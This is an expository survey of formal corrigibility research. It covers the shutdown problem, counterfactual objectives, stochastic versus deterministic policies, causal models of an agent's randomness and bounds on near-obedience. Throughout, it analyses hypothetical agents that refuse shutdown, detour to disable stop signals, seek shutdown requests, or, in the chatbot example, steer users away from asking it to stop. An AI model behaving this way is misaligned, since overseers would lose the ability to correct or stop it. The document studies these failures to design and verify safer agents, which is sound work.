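# Deterministic and stochastic policies in formal corrigibility and counterfactual objectives

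## What policies, corrigibility and counterfactual objectives are

An artificial agent is corrigible if it accepts, and does not work against, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Since 2015 researchers have proposed formal definitions of corrigibility and proved theorems about which agents have it, often for agents that always act the same way in the same situation. In practice, agents often act partly at random. A learning system tries random actions to discover their effects, a planner may break ties by chance, and a language model samples each piece of text from a probability distribution. Some of the theorems still hold for such agents and others fail, occasionally because of how an agent chooses between two equally good actions.

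### Agents, rewards and policies

An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot. Researchers usually model the agent's setting as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which an MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each step, a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution over starting states. The reward is a number that the designer wants the agent to make large. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action.

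A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation the agent can observe, an action or a probability for each action. A deterministic policy gives one action for each situation. A stochastic policy gives probabilities, and the agent draws its action from them. The value of a policy is the discounted total reward that the agent earns on average by following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}R(S_t,A_t,S_{t+1})\,\Big|\,S_0=s\Big].$$

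The average covers both the world's randomness and the agent's own, and the formula does not separate the two. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

An agent can randomize in two ways. In a whole-policy mixture, the agent randomly picks a deterministic policy at the start and follows it throughout. In step-by-step randomization, the agent makes an independent random draw at each decision. Suppose an agent refuses shutdown with probability 1/2, and its operators repeat the request after each refusal, up to ten requests. If the agent drew once at the start between "always refuse" and "always accept", it refuses all ten requests with probability 1/2, but if it draws independently each time, that probability falls to 1/1,024.

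The gap closes once the mixture can include policies that treat the third request differently from the first. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, in finite games, remembering everything lets a player replace any step-by-step randomization with an equivalent mixture over complete plans, and vice versa.

### The 2015 desiderata

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" to the field. In its informal description, a corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

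For the mathematics they narrowed this to a shutdown button and three time steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which and acts again. The agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function $U$, a numerical score for how things turn out. The programmers also have $U_N$, a first and possibly flawed attempt at stating the agent's normal goal. Soares and colleagues then listed what $U$ must do:

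1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must give no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It must give no incentive to cause the press.
4. It must give an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximize $U_N$.

The second and third items conflict. If $U$ assigns too little utility to shutting down, the agent gains by preventing the programmers from pressing the button. If it assigns too much, the agent gains by getting the button pressed. Soares and colleagues proved both results and knew of no $U$ that satisfied every item on the list. Hudson has since constructed goals that satisfy the first three items and the last, with an extension for the fourth.

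Later work has shortened the list. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, starts from a three-part version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage one. He also doubts that existing arguments establish how hard the problem is in the cases that matter most. That dispute is about how much depends on corrigibility, and it doesn't settle what a definition of corrigibility implies for an agent that randomizes.

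Every item on the 2015 list is about incentives, that is, about what $U$ rewards. Soares and colleagues could infer behavior from incentives because their agent always takes the "argmax", the action with the highest expected utility. (They write as if there were only ever one such action.) This inference fails for a stochastic agent. A softmax policy, for example, picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{v/T}$, where $v$ is the action's value and $T$ is a temperature. If accepting shutdown has a value 2 higher than refusing, and $T = 1$, the agent still refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{2})$, about 12%, even though its utility function meets the first item on the list.

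In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define their variant of corrigibility in terms of the agent's behaviour and its consequences, partly because behaviour is easier to test than incentives or intentions. They too assume deterministic decision rules, saying that stochastic ones "would unnecessarily complicate our analysis". Hudson's definitions, however, allow policies that assign probabilities to actions.

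### A task with a stop signal

Hudson illustrates the problem with a small grid on which an agent must reach a target. The direct path crosses a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request, and a button off the path disables the request. Hudson ranks the agent's options without assigning them numbers, so the numbers below are chosen to match that ranking.

Finishing a task gives a reward of 10. On the direct route, a stop signal comes with probability 1/2. If it comes, the agent can accept it and receive 0, or refuse it and finish the task. A detour reduces the reward by 1 and disables the signal. There is no discounting.

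| Policy | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse the signal | The agent always finishes | 10 |
| Detour | No signal comes, and the agent finishes at a cost of 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Direct route, accept the signal | The agent finishes half the time | ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5 |

The behavior the designers want, going straight to the task and stopping on request, ranks last. Forbidding refusal doesn't help much, because it removes the top row but leaves the detour ahead of the desired behavior, 9 to 5. Rewarding the agent for stopping can make it seek shutdown requests. In Hudson's grid, an agent rewarded for shutdown does best by looping back over the tile until a request comes. These failures correspond to the first three items of the 2015 list.

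Now let the agent randomize. Say it takes the direct route with probability $q$ and, if the signal comes, refuses with probability $r$. Its value is

$$q\,(5+5r)+(1-q)\cdot 9 \;=\; 9+q\,(5r-4).$$

The better route depends on the sign of $5r-4$. An agent does best to take the direct route if it will refuse more than four signals in five, and the detour if it will refuse fewer. Making the agent slightly more willing to stop therefore doesn't change its route until it accepts more than one signal in five. Beyond that point, it has a reason to disable the signal altogether.

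### Acting as if the stop signal could not come

One response is to change what the agent's score measures. A counterfactual objective scores the agent by what would happen under a condition that may not hold. A typical example is "act as if the stop signal could not come". The direct route is then worth 10 and the detour 9, because the detour protects against a signal that never comes under the scoring condition. The agent therefore takes the direct route, although in the real world the signal still comes half the time.

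Several designs have this form. Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, a method that compensates the agent for being stopped so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing the stop. They proved that such an agent chooses its first action exactly as a $U_N$-maximizer would if it believed that nobody would press the button. In Holtman's (2021) *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the agent models a world that differs by design from the real one, finds the best action in that world, and performs it in the real one. One application is an emergency stop button. Hudson's construction rewards each action with the value it would have if the agent could reject updates to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty, and then adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting them. In the example, going direct and accepting scores highest, at $10+\delta$, though it earns only 5 on the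 original task.

The bonus is needed to determine whether the agent accepts or refuses a signal when one comes. Scoring "as if the signal could not come" ranks the routes but doesn't distinguish accepting from refusing, because going direct scores 10 either way.

The condition also has two readings. "Given that no signal came" restricts the calculation to runs without a signal, while "if we had cut the wire" changes the world so that no signal can come. Both give 10 on the direct route, but they can differ when the agent influences which runs contain a signal. Soares and colleagues used the first reading, found that it could reward an agent for having its own button pressed after bad news, and suggested some form of the second as a possible fix.

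### Why theorists could assume determinism

The habit of considering only deterministic policies rests on a short argument about averages. Suppose a whole-policy mixture picks policy $\pi_i$ with probability $w_i$. Its value is the weighted average of the values of its parts, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

$$V(\text{mixture})=\sum_i w_i\,V(\pi_i)\;\le\;\max_i V(\pi_i).$$

So some deterministic policy does at least as well as the mixture. In the stop-signal task with $q=r=1/2$, the agent behaves like a mixture that goes direct and refuses with probability 1/4, goes direct and accepts with probability 1/4, and takes the detour with probability 1/2. The average is $2.5+1.25+4.5=8.25$, which matches the formula for step-by-step randomization and is well short of 10.

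For longer problems, the argument removes one random choice at a time, and *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a compact version. An optimal policy that randomizes after some history of events is equivalent to a mixture of policies that each take a single action after that history and agree everywhere else. The best of these does at least as well as their average, so the agent can adopt it and make one fewer random choice. Repeating this step for every history at which the agent randomizes leaves a deterministic optimal policy. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and also depends only on the current state, a textbook result that Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) restate in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*.

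By the same inequality, an exact maximizer can randomize without losing value only among options tied for best, because the average equals the maximum only if every part with positive weight attains the maximum. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) states the classical view that randomizing is permissible only between equally good options.

The argument requires a single agent, because an opponent who learns the agent's strategy before moving can exploit predictable play, as in rock-paper-scissors. It also requires a single fixed objective that averages in this way. Feinstein and colleagues show that with two separate costs, a coin flip can reach a compromise that no deterministic policy attains. The world must also react to the agent's actions and not to its policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies learning where this condition fails.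 *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes such settings as ones where rewards or transitions may depend directly on the policy. Converting step-by-step draws into a mixture also relies on the agent's memory. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) treats agents that act on a sensor reading alone, for which the best policy may have to be stochastic.

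Even where all the conditions hold, the conclusion is only about value. Replacing the 50–50 agent above with the best of its deterministic parts raises its value from 8.25 to 10, but lowers the probability that it accepts a signal from 1/2 to 0. Theorists can therefore ignore stochastic policies when they study how much reward an agent could earn, but doing so can remove the stopping behavior when they study whether an agent will stop.

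### Questions to put to any guarantee

Four questions will locate most of the trouble when someone applies a definition or theorem about corrigibility to an agent that randomizes.

1. Does it demand probability one? Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience requires that the agent shut down with probability 1 whenever a human requests it. An agent that accepts 999 signals in 1,000 fails this as surely as one that accepts none.

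2. Does it depend on how the agent breaks ties? Under "as if the signal could not come", accepting and refusing on the direct route both score 10. A proof that the agent maximizes this score is compatible with an agent that always stops, never stops, or flips a coin.

3. Does it condition on something that may never happen? After the detour no signal can come, so "the average outcome given that a signal came" is an average over no cases at all. A formula that contains such a term has no value there until someone supplies one.

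4. Was it proved for an agent that is still learning? The averaging argument compares policies whose values are already known. A learner has to estimate them from experience, and stop signals alter that experience. If it accepts every signal and counts the interrupted runs as zeros, its estimate for the direct route settles near 5, and it learns to take the detour.

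## Writing the agent's randomness into a causal model

Action probabilities are enough to compute an agent's average reward. But some questions about corrigibility, such as whether an agent that kept working would have shut down if someone had asked, require a causal model that includes the agent's randomness. Published models differ in where they put this randomness, and the choice can change the answer.

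### Structural causal influence models

Carey and Everitt state their definitions in a structural causal influence model (SCIM), which has three kinds of variable. Decision variables are what the agent chooses, utility variables are what the designer scores, and structure variables are everything else. Each structure or utility variable has a structural function, a fixed rule that computes its value from some of the other variables and one random input. The random inputs are independent of one another and are the world's only source of randomness.

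A decision variable comes with a list of things the agent can observe at that point, but without a function. The agent supplies the function by choosing a policy. After that, the random inputs determine every variable. Write $\varepsilon$ for one setting of all the random inputs and $W(\varepsilon)$ for the value that a variable $W$ then takes. The probability of a value $w$ is the total probability of the settings that produce it:

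$$P(W=w)=\sum_{\varepsilon\,:\,W(\varepsilon)=w}P(\varepsilon).$$

A small SCIM can represent the direct route of the stop-signal task. A structure variable $H$ records whether the signal comes, and its random input is a fair coin flip. The agent observes $H$ and then makes decision $D$, to continue or shut down. The utility is 10 if the agent continues and 0 if it shuts down.

An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(V=v)$, replaces the function for $V$ with the constant $v$ and leaves the other functions alone. "If we had cut the wire" is the intervention $\mathrm{do}(H=\text{no signal})$. A counterfactual uses each setting $\varepsilon$ twice, once in the original model and once in the altered one. The probability that $Y$ was in fact $y$ and that $W$ would have been $w$ under the intervention is

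$$P(W_{V=v}=w,\;Y=y)=\sum_{\varepsilon\,:\,W_{V=v}(\varepsilon)=w,\;Y(\varepsilon)=y}P(\varepsilon).$$

Because $\varepsilon$ stays the same, the altered run is another version of the same run, with the same luck.

In Carey and Everitt's shutdown problem, the agent makes two decisions. The first may influence whether the human requests shutdown. The second affects whether the agent actually shuts down, which in turn affects the human's utility. They separate deciding to shut down from shutting down because an agent can decide to shut down and fail to do so, for example if its first decision created subagents that refuse to stop.

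### A random input for the decision

Carey and Everitt assume deterministic decision rules, and build this into their model by giving random inputs only to the variables that are not decisions. For stochastic policies, they refer the reader to an earlier paper.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, had described a policy simply by its action probabilities. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, then introduced the SCIM and gave the decision a random input of its own. The paper that Carey and Everitt cite, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), does the same:

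$$D=\pi(\text{observations},\,\varepsilon^{D}).$$

Here $\varepsilon^{D}$ is a private noise variable, a random input used only in the agent's decision rule. The policy is deterministic for a fixed value of $\varepsilon^{D}$, and the same function gives a stochastic policy when $\varepsilon^{D}$ is drawn at random.

The 2021 paper must use functions because it defines what it means for a decision to respond to a variable. Under its definition, a policy responds to a variable $X$ if some intervention on $X$ changes the decision for some setting of the random inputs. $X$ has a "response incentive" if all optimal policies respond to it. One might want a shutdown button to have this property.

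The two versions of the decision being compared share the same noise, so it matters how the policy uses that noise. Suppose an agent flips a coin and continues with probability 1/2 whether or not anyone requests a stop. It might continue on heads and shut down on tails in both cases, ignoring the request. Or it might swap heads and tails when a request comes. The action probabilities are identical, but only the swapping agent responds to the request. This ambiguity doesn't affect whether a response incentive exists, because that requires every optimal policy to respond. The two policies earn the same expected utility, so if the swapping policy is optimal, so is the one that ignores the request.

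Adding private noise to Carey and Everitt's shutdown problem requires choosing the noise's distribution and whether the problem's two decisions share it. In *Agent Incentives*, the noise takes finitely many values and the model fixes their probabilities, so the policy cannot adjust them. No policy can continue 90% of the time if the noise is a single fair coin, but one can if it is a ten-sided die. The paper treats only one decision at a time, so it does not cover whether two decisions share their noise, which makes a difference in the shutdown problem.

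### Why the share lies between 8/9 and 1

Suppose an agent continues with probability 0.9 when no one requests a stop, and shuts down with probability 0.9 when someone does. Among the runs in which no one requested a stop and the agent continued, in what share would it have shut down if someone had requested one?

Suppose the agent's private noise is a fair ten-sided die, rolled independently of whether a request comes, and that without a request the agent continues on rolls of 1 to 9. If its rule for requests is to shut down on 1 to 9 as well, a request would have made it shut down in every run where it continued without one, so the share is 1. If its rule is instead to shut down on 2 to 10, it continues after a roll of 1 with or without a request. A request would then have made it shut down on only eight of those nine rolls, so the share is 8/9. Both rules have exactly the required probabilities.

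No rule can take the share outside this range. To see why, we can sort the noise values by what the agent would do with and without a request. Let $a$ be the total probability of the values that make it continue without a request and shut down with one.

| Without a request | With a request | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Shut down | $a$ |
| Continue | Continue | $0.9-a$ |
| Shut down | Shut down | $0.9-a$ |
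| Shut down | Continue | $a-0.8$ |

The probabilities of the two rows where the agent continues without a request must add up to 0.9, and so must those of the two rows where it shuts down with one. The last row has the remaining probability, $1-a-2(0.9-a)=a-0.8$. No probability can be negative, so $a$ lies between 0.8 and 0.9. The noise is independent of the request, so these probabilities are the same among runs without a request. The share is therefore $a/0.9$, which lies between 8/9 and 1.

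If the agent continues with probability $p$ when no one asks and shuts down with probability $q$ when someone does, the same argument gives

$$\frac{\max(0,\;p+q-1)}{p}\;\le\;\text{share}\;\le\;\min\!\Big(1,\frac{q}{p}\Big).$$

The two bounds are equal if the agent always obeys a request ($p=1$) or always continues without one ($q=1$). If the agent flips a fair coin in both cases, the bounds are 0 and 1. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) uses the same four-way split to show that a counterfactual probability can be completely undetermined.

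The share is what statisticians call a probability of necessity, the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both occurred. Here the cause is the absence of a request and the outcome is that the agent continues. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, which dates from 2000, derived the tightest possible bounds on such quantities. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives formulas for these bounds, which put $a$ between 0.8 and 0.9 for this agent, as in the table. An agent may have more than two options, such as asking the human to confirm. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved closed-form bounds for any number of actions and outcomes.

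Collecting more data doesn't narrow the range. Each run shows what the agent did with a request or without one, never both, so more runs only help estimate the two probabilities of 0.9 more precisely.

Many safety requirements avoid the problem, because the arrangement of the noise matters only when a definition compares two versions of the same run. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, for example, concerns the intervention $\mathrm{do}(\text{request})$. It requires the agent to shut down with probability 1 under that intervention, and both dice rules fail because they shut down with probability 0.9.

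### Resampling a language model or replaying its noise

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler draws one. Suppose a model kept working on a task, and its developers want to know what it would have done if the prompt had contained a stop request. They can add the request and rerun the model with either new random numbers or the ones from the original run.

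Beckers argues for sampling afresh. On his account the draw is genuinely undetermined, so the actual run carries no information about what would have happened under a different prompt. If the model wrote $y$ in response to prompt $x$, the distribution of what it would have written in response to $x^*$ is the ordinary one:

$$P^*(y^*\mid y,x,x^*)=P(y^*\mid x^*).$$

For the agent above, the answer is 0.9.

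Replaying requires a rule that turns random numbers into choices, and not every rule gives sensible results. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) considers a common sampling method that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per outcome, and picks the segment in which a random number falls. In its example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. With the segments in numerical order, the replay gives outcome 3, even though the intervention made outcome 3 less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Swapping the segments for outcomes 3 and 4 changes the result to outcome 4, so the answer depends on an arbitrary ordering.

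They proposed a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude such results. If outcome $i$ occurred, the replay may switch to outcome $j$ only if the probability of $j$ grew by a larger factor than that of $i$. The Gumbel-max construction satisfies it. For each option $i$, with probability $p_i$, draw a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, and choose the option with the largest

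$$\log p_i+g_i.$$

Each option then wins with probability exactly $p_i$. For the counterfactual, keep every $g_i$ and put in the new probabilities.

Oberst and Sontag proved that, with only two options, stability means no noise value can move the choice against the change in probabilities. This sets the last row of the table above to zero, so $a=0.8$ and the share is 8/9, the bottom of the range. The gap is much wider for the agent that flips a fair coin in both cases. The share is 1/2 under resampling but 0 under Gumbel-max, because the choice stays the same when the probabilities do. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that stability is an assumption, and no data can test it.

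Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built the construction into the samplers of two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Their program records the state of the random number generator at each token so it can reproduce the same noise later. They took the models' answers to 2,000 questions, replaced one token at a time, and generated the rest of each answer with both replayed and fresh noise. Replayed noise kept the text closer to the original but didn't keep everything else the same. When they renamed the heroine of a short story from Lyra to Maeve, the replayed story matched the original for a few sentences, then diverged and ended more happily.

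If no one recorded the noise, it can be inferred. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) sample noise values that would have produced the observed text, then run an altered model on them. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris and generated the edited model's counterpart to each. Only 54.6% of the counterparts mentioned Rome, and unrelated details changed too. These side effects would have been harder to see with fresh noise, since two independent samples differ anyway.

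The main argument for fixed noise is that it removes luck from a comparison. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) runs different models on the same noise values to compare their scores. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the noise behind a piece of generated student writing and replays it on a changed input to produce a counterfactual version.

Resampling needs no access to the sampler, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can only query. It also assumes nothing about how the noise carries over from one prompt to another. Beckers points out that Gumbel-max favors the original output, which makes it poorly suited to finding small prompt changes that alter the output a lot. A stop request is such a change, and Gumbel-max will make an agent look as unresponsive to it as the probabilities allow. For models that reason at length before answering, *Thought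 Branches* (2025) argues that a single chain of reasoning is not enough evidence about the model, and resamples continuations from several points along the chain.

Fixed noise has a further weakness when agents choose from menus. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a text game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear. In the counterfactual scene, the animal is a lion and option 2 means confronting it. Replaying the noise favors the token "2", so a cautious agent appears reckless. They instead classify each action by its meaning, here cautious or courageous, and carry that over to the new scene. In tests on text games, short biographies and Reddit comments, this preserved meaning better than token-level replay. The same problem would arise if "1" meant "shut down" before a change to the menu and "continue" after it.

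For requirements stated as interventions, such as obedience, resampling is the right measurement. It consists of adding the request, running the model many times, and counting how often it stops. A claim that a particular run would have stopped is different, and should come with either the full range of possible values or the rule that connects the noise with and without the request.

### One coin or two

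The shutdown problem involves two decisions, which raises the question of whether they share noise. Suppose an agent first sets a shutdown code, 0 or 1, and later, on request, must enter the matching code to shut down. The deterministic policy that sets and enters 0 is obedient, and so is the one that sets and enters 1. An agent might choose between them at random so that outsiders can't guess the code.

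If it flips one coin at the start and follows the chosen policy throughout, a whole-policy mixture, the codes always match. Now let it flip a separate coin at each decision, and suppose the second decision can't see the first. If the agent sets code 1 with probability $s$ and enters 1 with probability $t$, the codes match with probability

$$st+(1-s)(1-t).$$

With $s=1/2$ this is 1/2, whatever $t$ is. The agent fails half of all requests, even though each of its actions is one that an obedient policy would take. If the agent can see the code when it makes the second decision, it can avoid these failures by choosing the code at random and then entering what it sees. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the agent observes a coin at the first decision and must name the result at the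 second. The agent is always right if it can see its first decision when it makes the second, and right half the time if it can't.

By Kuhn's theorem, the two kinds of randomization are interchangeable in finite games if the agent has perfect recall, meaning that at every decision it remembers everything it has observed and done. Replacing one kind with the other then gives the same distribution over outcomes, whatever the other players do.

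A policy that randomizes at each step can replace a mixture. After any history, its probability of taking an action is the share of weight held by policies that choose that action, among the policies in the mixture that could have led to that history. For the even mixture of "always refuse" and "always accept" that faced ten shutdown requests, the replacement refuses the first request with probability 1/2. After a refusal, only "always refuse" is still possible, so the replacement refuses every later request with probability 1. It therefore refuses all ten with probability 1/2, as the mixture does.

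Remembering actions without observations isn't always enough. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the agent observes a signal, 1 or 2, chooses whether to do $a$, and then chooses whether to do $b$, knowing only whether it did $a$. One deterministic policy does $a$ only on signal 1, and does $b$ exactly when it did $a$. The other always does $a$ and never does $b$. Under an even mixture of the two policies, an agent that did $a$ after signal 1 does $b$ half the time, and one that did $a$ after signal 2 never does $b$. The agent can't tell these situations apart when it chooses whether to do $b$, so no single probability of doing $b$ fits both.

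Going from step-by-step randomization to a mixture is easier. The agent makes all its draws in advance, one for each situation it might face, and the results together form a deterministic policy. This works unless the agent is absent-minded, meaning it can face the same decision twice in one run without knowing it, like the absent-minded driver of game theory. An advance draw would then force the same action both times, while fresh draws could differ. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) notes that under absent-mindedness, a policy that uses either kind of randomization may have no equivalent that uses the other.

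In a SCIM the random inputs are independent, so giving each decision its own private noise produces step-by-step randomization. A whole-policy mixture can be modelled by adding the coin as a structure variable that both decisions observe. The decision rules can then be deterministic functions of the coin, so even Carey and Everitt's framework can express the mixture. In game theory, a "mixed" policy shares one source of randomness across decisions, while a "behavioural" policy randomizes each decision independently. But Carey, Lee and Evans follow earlier work on causal models in using "mixed policy" for the kind that game theorists call behavioural.

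A language model makes a fresh random draw for each token, but each draw also depends on the earlier text still in its context window. If the model wrote its shutdown code in that text, it can read the code back. If the code has left the context window by the time a request comes, and nothing else records it, the model has to guess.

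## Checking requirements that must hold with probability one

Obedience with probability one is only part of Carey and Everitt's definition of a controllable agent. The definition supports guarantees that the agent benefits the human and that the human stays in control. A nearly obedient agent keeps most of the guarantee of benefit, but it loses the guarantee of control unless something limits the harm a refusal can do.

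### Shutdown instructability

In Carey and Everitt's shutdown problem, influence runs along a chain:

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U.$$

The agent makes two decisions, $D_1$ and $D_2$. Between them, the human, who has information $pa^H$, either requests shutdown ($H=0$) or doesn't ($H=1$). $S=0$ means that the agent and any subagents have shut down. $U$ is the human's utility, with zero as the neutral level, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility the human would have had in the same run if the agent had shut down. A policy is beneficial if $\mathbb{E}[U]\ge 0$.

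Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend with it. It can steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new chat window after the user does. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it avoids both problems and one more:

1. Obedience, as defined earlier: $P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$.
2. Vigilance: with probability one, the human requests shutdown whenever $\mathbb{E}[U\mid pa^H]<\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid pa^H]$, that is, whenever their information implies that letting the agent proceed is worse on average than shutting it down.
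3. Caution: $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\ge 0$. Shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

Vigilance is a property of the human and the agent together. A human who requests shutdown every time is vigilant, and so is one who requests it less often because the agent keeps them well informed. Caution is also needed because switching off an agent that has taken over a power grid might do so much harm that a vigilant human would never request it.

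Weak instructability keeps vigilance and caution but replaces obedience with $P(S\neq 0,\,H=0)=0$, so the agent never refuses a request it actually receives. An agent that would refuse a request in a situation where nobody ever makes one is weakly instructable but not instructable.

A related property, *shutdown alignment*, requires the agent to shut down with probability one whenever proceeding would be worse on average for the human, whether or not anyone asks it to. One of Carey and Everitt's example policies manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user says, but it is still shutdown aligned because it works out what the user values and shuts down whenever it should.

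### Why an instructable policy is beneficial

The proof goes through the situations the human might be in. Suppose that for some $pa^H$ that can occur, proceeding is worse on average than shutting down. A vigilant human then requests shutdown, and an obedient agent complies. But if the agent shuts down, $U$ and $U_{S=0}$ are the same, so proceeding wasn't worse after all. This contradiction means that $\mathbb{E}[U\mid pa^H]\ge\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid pa^H]$ in every situation that can occur. Averaging over situations and then applying caution gives

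$$\mathbb{E}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\;\ge\;0.$$

Obedience concerns a request imposed from outside, while the proof needs the agent to obey requests that the human actually makes in a particular situation. An average of probabilities can equal 1 only if each of them is 1, so the agent obeys an imposed request in every situation that occurs. If the human was going to make the request anyway, imposing it changes nothing, so the agent also obeys the requests that the human actually makes.

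Neither fact depends on a deterministic policy. If the agent has a private noise variable, the averages simply run over that noise too.

Determinism simplifies another of Carey and Everitt's proofs. They show that a shutdown-aligned policy must be weakly instructable if it doesn't shut down indiscriminately, its second decision determines whether it shuts down, it remains uncertain about the human's values, and it is cautious. The proof assumes that, given what the agent observes at $D_2$, its choice is independent of whether the human has reason to want a shutdown. This holds for a deterministic rule and for a fresh random draw at $D_2$. It can fail for a whole-policy mixture, because the same coin influences both $D_2$ and, through $D_1$, the human's situation. Including the coin among the agent's observations at $D_2$ repairs the proof.

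### Mixtures of instructable policies

Suppose a whole-policy mixture picks policy $\pi_i$ with probability $w_i$, and every $\pi_i$ is instructable in the same shutdown problem. The mixture is then instructable too. It obeys with probability one because every $\pi_i$ does, and its expected utility under shutdown is at least zero because it is a weighted average of the policies' expected utilities, which are all at least zero.

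Vigilance takes slightly more work, because the human may not know which policy the agent drew. Let $w_i(pa^H)$ be the probability that the agent is following $\pi_i$, given the human's information. Then

$$\mathbb{E}^{\text{mix}}[U-U_{S=0}\mid pa^H]=\sum_i w_i(pa^H)\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi_i}[U-U_{S=0}\mid pa^H].$$

If the left side is negative, at least one term on the right is negative. The policy in that term ensures vigilance, so the human requests shutdown on seeing $pa^H$. In the model, the request depends only on $pa^H$ and the human's own noise, so the human makes the same request when facing the mixture.

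The converse fails. Suppose two policies look the same to the human, but one is worth 10 to the human and the other −4. Shutdown is worth 0, and the human doesn't request it. The harmful policy isn't instructable, because the human should have stopped it. An even mixture of the two is worth 3 on average, so the human has no reason to stop it, and it is instructable if both policies are obedient. The definition permits this, even though half the runs do harm that nobody notices, because it measures vigilance and benefit by averages.

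The result also depends on making a single draw at the start, because separate draws at each decision can break obedience, as in the shutdown codes example.

### When obedience is only nearly certain

Suppose the agent obeys a shutdown request with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and a refusal leaves the human at most $\Delta$ worse off than shutdown would have. The human is still vigilant and the agent still cautious.

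The earlier argument needs one change. In situations where proceeding is at least as good as shutting down on average, the human loses nothing. In the others, the human requests shutdown, and $U$ differs from $U_{S=0}$ only in runs where the agent refuses. Those runs have total probability at most $\varepsilon$ and cost at most $\Delta$ each, so

$$\mathbb{E}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]-\varepsilon\Delta\;\ge\;-\varepsilon\Delta.$$

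No better bound is possible in general. If the human always asks, shutdown has utility 0, and each refusal lowers utility by exactly $\Delta$, then an agent that refuses with probability $\varepsilon$ has expected utility $-\varepsilon\Delta$. If the human instead misses a needed request with probability at most $\eta$, and a miss also lowers utility by at most $\Delta$, the same argument gives a bound of $-(\varepsilon+\eta)\Delta$.

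Suppose the probability of a refusal is at most $\varepsilon=0.001$. If the loss from a refusal is at most 10, the value of a finished task in the stop-signal example, the expected loss is at most 0.01. If the loss could be 10 billion, the expected loss could reach 10 million. Keeping it to 0.01 would then require $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$, a rate nobody could confirm by counting refusals.

The figure $\varepsilon$ is also an average over situations. An agent that refuses one request in 1,000 at random has $\varepsilon=0.001$. So does an agent that refuses every request in one particular situation, if that situation arises in one run in 1,000. If humans only ever ask in that situation, the second agent refuses every real request. The bound holds for both, because it already assumes the worst case. A stricter condition rules out the second agent by requiring obedience with probability at least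 $1-\varepsilon$ in each situation separately:

$$P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0),\,pa^H)\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } pa^H \text{ that can occur.}$$

If the human requests shutdown in a fraction $r$ of runs, the loss is then at most $r\varepsilon\Delta$. Checking this condition means requesting shutdown in many situations. *ShutdownMod* (2026) does something similar by testing responses to shutdown requests at different points in recorded agent runs.

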